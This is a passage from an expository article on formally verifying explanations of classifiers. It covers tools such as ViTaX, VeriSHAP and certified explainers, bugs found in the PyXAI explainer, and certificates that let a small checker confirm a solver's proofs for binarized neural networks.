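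The two convolutional networks had also been trained in a way that makes robustness easier to prove, and ordinary networks of the same size would probably be harder to verify. De Palma and colleagues compared FaVeX only with other verifier-based procedures, not with attribution heatmaps.

### A guarantee against one wrong class

Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, did include LIME and Anchors in their comparison, but their tool, ViTaX, proves a different claim. The user names one dangerous mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 kph sign. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly the score of that target class responds to them, using the plain gradient. It then finds the longest run of top-ranked pixels, A, for which the verifier can prove:

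for all x that differ from v only in A, by at most ε: score of the original class > score of the target class

A set of features is sufficient if fixing them preserves the prediction however the other features change. Here, the listed pixels change and the others stay fixed, so the proof does not show that the listed pixels are sufficient. It also rules out only the target class, so the classifier could still predict a third class.

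Allowing more pixels to change can only make the proof harder, so ViTaX can find the longest run by binary search. For 784 pixels, this takes about 10 verifier calls, while freeing pixels one at a time takes 784.

Wang and colleagues explained 100 images from each dataset. They adapted LIME and Anchors to return sets of pixels that preserve the prediction with high probability. Their fidelity score measures roughly how far the target's score rises when the listed pixels change by ε in the worst direction.

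| Method | MNIST: pixels | MNIST: seconds | MNIST: fidelity | GTSRB: pixels | GTSRB: seconds | GTSRB: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, adapted | 44 | 3.4 | 0.09 | 47 | 4.7 | 0.32 |
| Anchors, adapted | 42 | 4.1 | 0.11 | 75 | 8.7 | 0.57 |
| VeriX | 472 | 700 | 0.16 | 765 | 1,536 | 0.10 |
| ViTaX | 121 | 12 | 0.56 | 31 | 47 | 0.78 |

ViTaX's high fidelity is expected because, unlike the other methods, it selects the pixels that most affect the target's score. In another test, Wang and colleagues kept the listed pixels and replaced the rest with pixels from images of the target class. On GTSRB, the network predicted a class other than the target 93% of the time with VeriX's pixels, 70% with ViTaX's, 60% with LIME's and 56% with Anchors'. VeriX's lists come with a proof, but its result was still below 100%, presumably because the replacement pixels differed from the originals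 by more than ε.

Wang and colleagues count a short list as an advantage. It would be one for a sufficient set, but a short list from ViTaX means that the proof failed after only a few pixels. When ε increases, ViTaX's lists shrink, while sufficient sets generally have to grow. A weaker verifier also produces shorter lists. On a small MNIST network, an exact verifier proved the claim for an average of 130 pixels in 31 seconds, while an approximate one proved it for 111 in 2 seconds.

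Wang and colleagues also ranked the pixels by Integrated Gradients, which gave longer lists than the plain gradient. More of the top-ranked pixels could change before the proof failed, which suggests that Integrated Gradients was worse at finding the pixels that push the network towards the target.

They ran ViTaX on five more complex MNIST networks, the largest with 693,802 parameters, and needed less than 70 seconds per image. For these networks they used a different verifier, CP-Star, which Hashemi and others introduced in a 2025 paper on probabilistic robustness analysis. Wang and colleagues don't list CP-Star among the methods guaranteed to cover every possible output, so the results for these networks may hold only with high probability.

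### Bounds on the SHAP scores themselves

A verifier can also check attribution scores directly. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) calculates lower and upper bounds on a feature's exact interventional SHAP score for a neural network. All earlier exact methods for networks went through every set of features, so researchers could test estimators such as KernelSHAP only on toy networks or on other kinds of model.

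Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, groups the sets of features instead of listing them:

1. Put all the sets without feature i into one group, and use bound propagation to find the smallest and largest change that fixing i could cause for any set in the group.
2. Choose another feature j, and split the group into the sets that contain j and the sets that don't.
3. Find new bounds for each part, multiply them by the part's total Shapley weight, and add them up.
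4. Continue splitting until the bounds are close enough.

Suppose fixing feature i changes the average output by between −0.1 and 0.5. The score then lies in that range, so its sign is unknown. After a split on feature j, each part has half the weight. If the change is between 0.2 and 0.5 when j is fixed and between 0 and 0.2 when it isn't, the score is between 0.1 and 0.35, which proves that it is positive.

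The weight of each part has a simple formula, so nobody has to add up its individual sets. If the splits so far have put r features in and left s − r out, the weight is:

1 / ( (s + 1) × C(s, r) )

where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r features out of s. For a linear model, the first step already gives the exact score. For a ReLU network, splitting can stop as soon as the change is linear within each part. In the worst case, the number of parts still grows exponentially, as we would expect for a #P-hard problem.

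Boetius and colleagues report that the method handles far larger collections of feature sets than earlier exact methods. Someone can use its bounds on the exact scores to prove that one feature scores higher than another, or that the SHAP tool ranked them in the wrong order. The bounds can't establish whether the higher-scoring feature is relevant to the prediction, because even exact scores can be misleading about relevance.

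### Larger networks

To reach larger networks, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, verify a smaller network in place of the original. They merge neurons that behave similarly near the instance and add error margins, so that the reduced network outputs ranges that always contain the original's outputs. Any set of features that is sufficient for the reduced network is therefore sufficient for the original. A set that fails on the reduced network may still be sufficient for the original, so they gradually restore neurons and try again. They also tested heuristic methods and found that, in most cases, the selected features were not sufficient.

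Another way is to use networks that are easier to verify. A neural additive model adds up the outputs of small networks that take one feature each. A verifier can bound each small network separately, which takes much less computation than bounding a large one. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) gives a method in which the number of verifier calls grows only logarithmically with the number of features. The paper also says that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

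We can check explanations of much larger image classifiers if we weaken the claim. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) explain the output of ResNet50, a network with about 25 million parameters, in about six seconds per image. They call a set of pixels sufficient if the network gives the same class when a chosen masking value replaces all the other pixels. Checking this takes one run of the network instead of a proof about infinitely many inputs. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) shows the same difference in computational complexity. Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete when there is only one replacement to test, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the class has to stay the same for every change to the other inputs within a region.

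The weaker claim implies little about other inputs. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a small set of pixels is enough for the classifier to output "ladybug" when the rest of the image is masked. Restoring a few more pixels from the original photograph changes the output to a young newt. This could not happen if the set were sufficient for all inputs.

The largest network with proven sufficient sets seems to be the seven-layer one that De Palma and colleagues used, with 17.2 million parameters. They describe such networks as small compared with those in many real applications.

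### Language models

No published method seems to prove that a set of words is sufficient for the output of a large language model. One obstacle is the size of these models, and another is that text changes by whole words rather than by small numerical amounts, so it is unclear what a distance ε should mean. La Malfa and others studied such explanations for language-processing models in 2021, but De Palma and colleagues still expect the methods to need substantial changes for text.

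Work on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, has so far proved more limited claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) extracts a small circuit from a transformer and uses a solver either to prove that it makes the same decisions as a simple symbolic program on a specified set of inputs or to find a counterexample. Verifying whole language models is outside the paper's stated scope. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) approximates a transformer with a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states, and tests the automaton instead. The paper's formal guarantees apply only to a restricted transformer architecture.

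## How far the checker itself can be trusted

When a solver reports that a rule has no counterexample, it has proved something about a formula. The proof applies to the classifier in use only if every link between the two holds:

| Link | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Encoding | The formula gives some inputs a different class from the classifier |
| Arithmetic | The solver adds numbers exactly, while the classifier rounds them |
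| Feature ranges | The formula leaves out values that occur, or allows values that can't |
| Solver | A bug makes it miss a solution |
| Explainer's code | It asks the solver the wrong question or misreads the answer |

Rounding is easy to overlook, but it can change which class wins. Suppose two trees add 0.1 and 0.2 to the score of class A, and one tree adds 0.3 to the score of class B. The classes tie in exact arithmetic, but in standard double-precision arithmetic 0.1 + 0.2 comes to 0.30000000000000004, so A wins. These differences matter only where two scores are almost equal. An explainer can allow for them by treating an input as a counterexample whenever another class comes within a small margin of winning.

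An encoding that was once correct can become wrong when other software changes. PyXAI, an explainer for tree-based models, reads models trained with XGBoost, which adds a base score to the trees' outputs. According to PyXAI's *Release Notes*, newer versions of XGBoost store this score differently, and PyXAI gave wrong predictions and explanations for them until version 2.0.0. With two classes, XGBoost converts a base score p to ln(p/(1 − p)) before adding it. If p is 0.2 and the trees add up to 0.5, the total is −0.89 and the class is 0. A program that added 0.2 directly would get 0.7 and class 1. Comparing the encoding's predictions with the classifier's on a few hundred inputs would probably reveal an error like this, but not one that affects only rare inputs.

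### Which answers can be checked by running the classifier

A forest of two trees shows why errors do more harm to one of the solver's answers than to the other. The first tree votes for class 1 if x₁ = 1, and the second if x₂ = 1. The instance (1, 1) has class 1, and the claim is that {1} is sufficient. Whether this is true depends on how the forest classifies (1, 0), where the vote is tied.

| Formula gives ties to | Classifier gives ties to | Solver's report | Is {1} really sufficient? |
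|---|---|---|---|
| class 0 | class 1 | (1, 0) is a counterexample | Yes |
| class 1 | class 0 | There is no counterexample | No |

In the first case, running the classifier on (1, 0) gives class 1, which exposes the mistake. In the second case, the solver returns no input to run. Trying inputs at random would soon find the exception here, but with 50 yes/no features there could be only one exception among a quadrillion inputs.

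If running the classifier on a counterexample confirms it, the counterexample holds even if the solver or the encoding is faulty. Anyone with the original boosted trees could rerun the counterexamples to Anchors' and LIME's explanations from the 2019 experiment. Where an explanation passed the test, that result still relies on the solver and the encoding being correct.

Checking that a set is minimal is also easier than checking that it is sufficient. The deletion procedure keeps a feature only when the solver finds a counterexample with that feature left free. The counterexample still holds when the feature is removed from the final set, because the final set contains no features beyond those fixed at that step. A minimal sufficient set of nine features can therefore come with nine counterexamples that anyone can check by running the classifier, and only sufficiency needs a proof.

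### The dispute over PyXAI

In 2025, Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva published *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*, a study of errors in PyXAI. They distinguished explanations that were not sufficient from those that were sufficient but not minimal. PyXAI's developers replied in *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*.

They accepted that PyXAI had a bug. For random forests with two classes, it handled tied votes incorrectly, and some of its explanations were wrong as a result. They fixed the bug and said that such cases did not seem frequent and would probably be rarer in forests with more trees. (With two classes and one vote per tree, an odd number of trees rules out ties altogether.)

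PyXAI's developers attributed most of the other reported errors to a difference in definitions. In their example, a model allows a medication if the patient is over 5 and not over 30, or over 5 and unvaccinated. The patient is 25 and unvaccinated. Age alone determines the prediction, so by the definition used so far, the only minimal sufficient set is {age}. But PyXAI builds its explanations from the thresholds in the trees, and it gives two: "over 5 and not over 30" and "over 5 and unvaccinated". The study counts the second as not minimal because it includes a condition on vaccination. The developers reply that this explanation covers patients whom "age = 25" doesn't, such as an unvaccinated 40-year-old.

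Both rules are true of the model, so this isn't an error in the same sense as the tie-break bug. But a reader who concluded from the second rule that vaccination is relevant to this patient's prediction would be wrong, at least under the first section's definition of relevance.

The developers also disputed two errors in contrastive explanations (minimal changing sets). PyXAI treats "over 5" and "over 30" as separate yes/no variables, so it needs extra constraints, which the developers call a domain theory, to exclude a patient who is over 30 but not over 5. They say that PyXAI should use this theory and that the two errors disappear when it does. Whether an explanation is correct can therefore depend on the user's settings as well as on the code.

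Marques-Silva acknowledged in the 2026 SAT talk that the guarantees of logic-based explanation matter only if people can validate the explainers for bugs.

### An explainer proved correct

One remedy is to prove the explainer's algorithm correct with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. In *Certified Logic Based Explainable AI* (2023), Hurault and Marques-Silva did this for monotonic classifiers with the proof assistant Coq. They then extracted a program from the proofs and used it to compute explanations.

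The algorithm finds a minimal sufficient set by combining the deletion procedure with the two-run check from the previous section. It tries to free each feature in turn, running the classifier once with the free features at their lowest values and once with them at their highest. If the two classes differ, it keeps the feature fixed.

*Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of admission to a master's course. A student needs a degree in computer science, mathematics or electrical engineering, either an exam mark of at least 60 or a year of work experience, and at least two of three further qualifications. One student has only the computer science degree, a mark of 70, no work experience and the first two qualifications. This student would be rejected without the degree, without either of the two qualifications, or with a mark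 below 60, so the algorithm keeps those four features and frees the other four. It runs the classifier 16 times in all.

This method runs the classifier itself, so it needs neither a formula nor a solver. But the proof assumes that the classifier is monotonic. Suppose a classifier flags blood pressure readings that are too low or too high, and has flagged a reading of 200. It also flags the lowest and highest possible readings, so the algorithm would leave blood pressure free and wrongly conclude that the prediction doesn't depend on it.

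Hurault and Marques-Silva also proved that the algorithms work for a larger family, which they call stable classifiers. They report that their experiments show that the approach scales, which is plausible because finding one explanation takes only two runs of the classifier per feature. Contet, Defourné and Hurault (2025), in *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations*, extended the work to listing the explanations of monotonic classifiers.

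### A proof that a small program can check

Proving a modern solver correct would be much harder, because solvers are large programs full of optimisations. Another remedy is to have the solver output a proof, called a certificate, whenever it reports that no solution exists. A much smaller program then checks the certificate. If a bug leads the solver to a false conclusion, the check fails.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built such a system for binarized neural networks in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*. Each neuron in these networks outputs 1 exactly when enough of its inputs have the right values. One of their examples has a single neuron and five constraints:

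- x₁ is true or x₂ is false.
- x₁ is false or x₃ is true.
- An odd number of the statements "x₁ is true", "x₂ is false" and "x₃ is false" hold.
- x₄ is false.
- The neuron's output, x₄, is true exactly when at least two of the statements "x₁ is true", "x₂ is false" and "x₃ is true" hold.

The certificate shows in a few steps that no values satisfy all five:

1. Since x₄ is false, at most one of the neuron's three statements holds. So if x₃ is true, x₁ must be false and x₂ must be true.
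2. That would violate the first constraint, so x₃ is false.
3. By the second constraint, x₁ is false, and then by the first, x₂ is false.
4. Two of the statements in the third constraint now hold, which is an even number, so the constraints contradict each other.

Finding a proof like this can take a long search, but checking it only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. Yang and colleagues formally verified their checker down to its machine code. A separate program adds hints to the solver's proof before the check, but nobody has to trust that program, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow.

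Earlier systems translated every neuron into many simple clauses, which made the formulas and proofs very large. Yang and colleagues' solver and checker both treat each neuron as a single constraint, which avoids this growth and keeps the formula close to the network's structure. These networks need no floating-point arithmetic, so the rounding problem doesn't arise.

Certification exposed a bug in Yang and colleagues' own solver. The solver keeps a running count of how many of a neuron's statements hold. In some cases it reverses the statements, but it failed to update what it was counting, so it drew wrong conclusions. They say that ordinary testing would not easily have found the bug.

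The system was tested on robustness, which asks whether changing a limited number of input bits can change the network's output. Sufficiency can be put in the same form by fixing the features in S and asking whether any input with those values gives a different output. But the certificate covers only the formula, not whether the formula matches the classifier. In the two-tree example, a solver using the wrong tie rule could produce a valid certificate for the false claim that {1} is sufficient.

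### Certified counting

Yang and colleagues also certify approximate counts, such as the number of inputs on which a rule fails. The counter adds random constraints, each requiring an odd number of certain statements to be true. Each constraint roughly halves the number of solutions. When few enough remain, the counter lists them and doubles the count once for each constraint added. If 37 solutions remain after ten constraints, the estimate is 37 × 2¹⁰ = 37,888.

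The certificate for this run records the number of constraints and the 37 solutions. The checker tests the solutions one by one, then has the solver produce a proof that there is no 38th, and verifies that proof too. The counter actually repeats the procedure several times and combines the results. For a true count N and an estimate c, it guarantees:

Pr( N/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε)N ) ≥ 1 − δ

The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has checked the proof of this theorem. Yang and colleagues used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, which give the same factor of 1.8 and 80% confidence as in Narodytska and colleagues' test of Anchors. The certificate shows that the counter followed the procedure, but it can't show that the random choices were random, and it doesn't make the estimate more precise.

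In the test of Anchors, rules for the adult data held for only about two thirds of the inputs they covered. A certified count of the exceptions to such a rule can refute a promise of 95% precision. If the estimated exception rate is 35%, the true rate is at least 35%/1.8, or about 19%, which refutes the promise with at least 80% confidence. Any estimate above 9% would be enough. Counting the inputs where the rule holds would not refute the promise, because with an estimate of 65% the true figure could be as high as 100%. Both calculations assume that we know exactly how many inputs the rule covers, which is easy to calculate if every combination of values counts. A smaller δ would increase the confidence but require more repetitions.

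### What the checking costs

The benchmark had 960 robustness problems. In 125 of them, no permitted change altered the output, so the solver had to prove that no solution existed. The time limits were 500 seconds for solving and 5,000 for counting.

| Task | Problems | Answered | Answered and checked | Average seconds to answer | Average seconds to answer and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove there is no solution | 125 | 125 | 124 | 16 | 44 |
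| Count the solutions | 960 | 832 | 827 | 127 | 345 |

The published scores include penalties for timeouts, which the averages in the table exclude. This calculation assumes that the penalty was twice as large when checking was included, as the scores for the slower tools imply. If so, both tasks take a little under three times as long with checking.

Writing the certificates also reduced the number of problems the counter finished, from 868 to 832, even though the run without certificates had a lower memory limit. But the older method, which translated neurons into clauses, produced fully checked counts for only 41 problems, because its certificates had to record the values of a huge number of auxiliary variables.

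### Models without a certified tool

In a 2024 survey, Marques-Silva reported certified explanations only for monotonic classifiers. Random forests may be next, since an unfinished GitHub project by rozlynd, *Formally Certified Random Forest Explainer*, uses the same approach of proving an algorithm correct in Coq and extracting a program.

Checking that a set of features is sufficient hardly requires a special tool when the classifier is a decision tree. The explainer can list every leaf with a class other than the predicted one and, for each, a feature in the set whose value rules out the path to that leaf. Anyone can check this list against the tree.

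There seems to be no certified explainer for boosted trees, although many of the tests of Anchors, LIME and SHAP used these models. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (2025) describes how to translate any tree ensemble into purely yes/no constraints. Ordinary SAT solvers can write certificates for such formulas, and verified checkers exist for those certificates, so the translation could remove the need to trust the solver. Someone would still have to verify the translation.

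The gap is widest for ReLU networks. Yang and colleagues report that no fully verified proof checker exists for the standard network verifiers, and that tools in the annual verification competitions have repeatedly given wrong answers. Anyone with the largest network from the previous section could rerun the counterexamples for individual pixels, but the claim that the 327 unlisted pixels can all vary within ε without changing the class depends on the verifier being correct.
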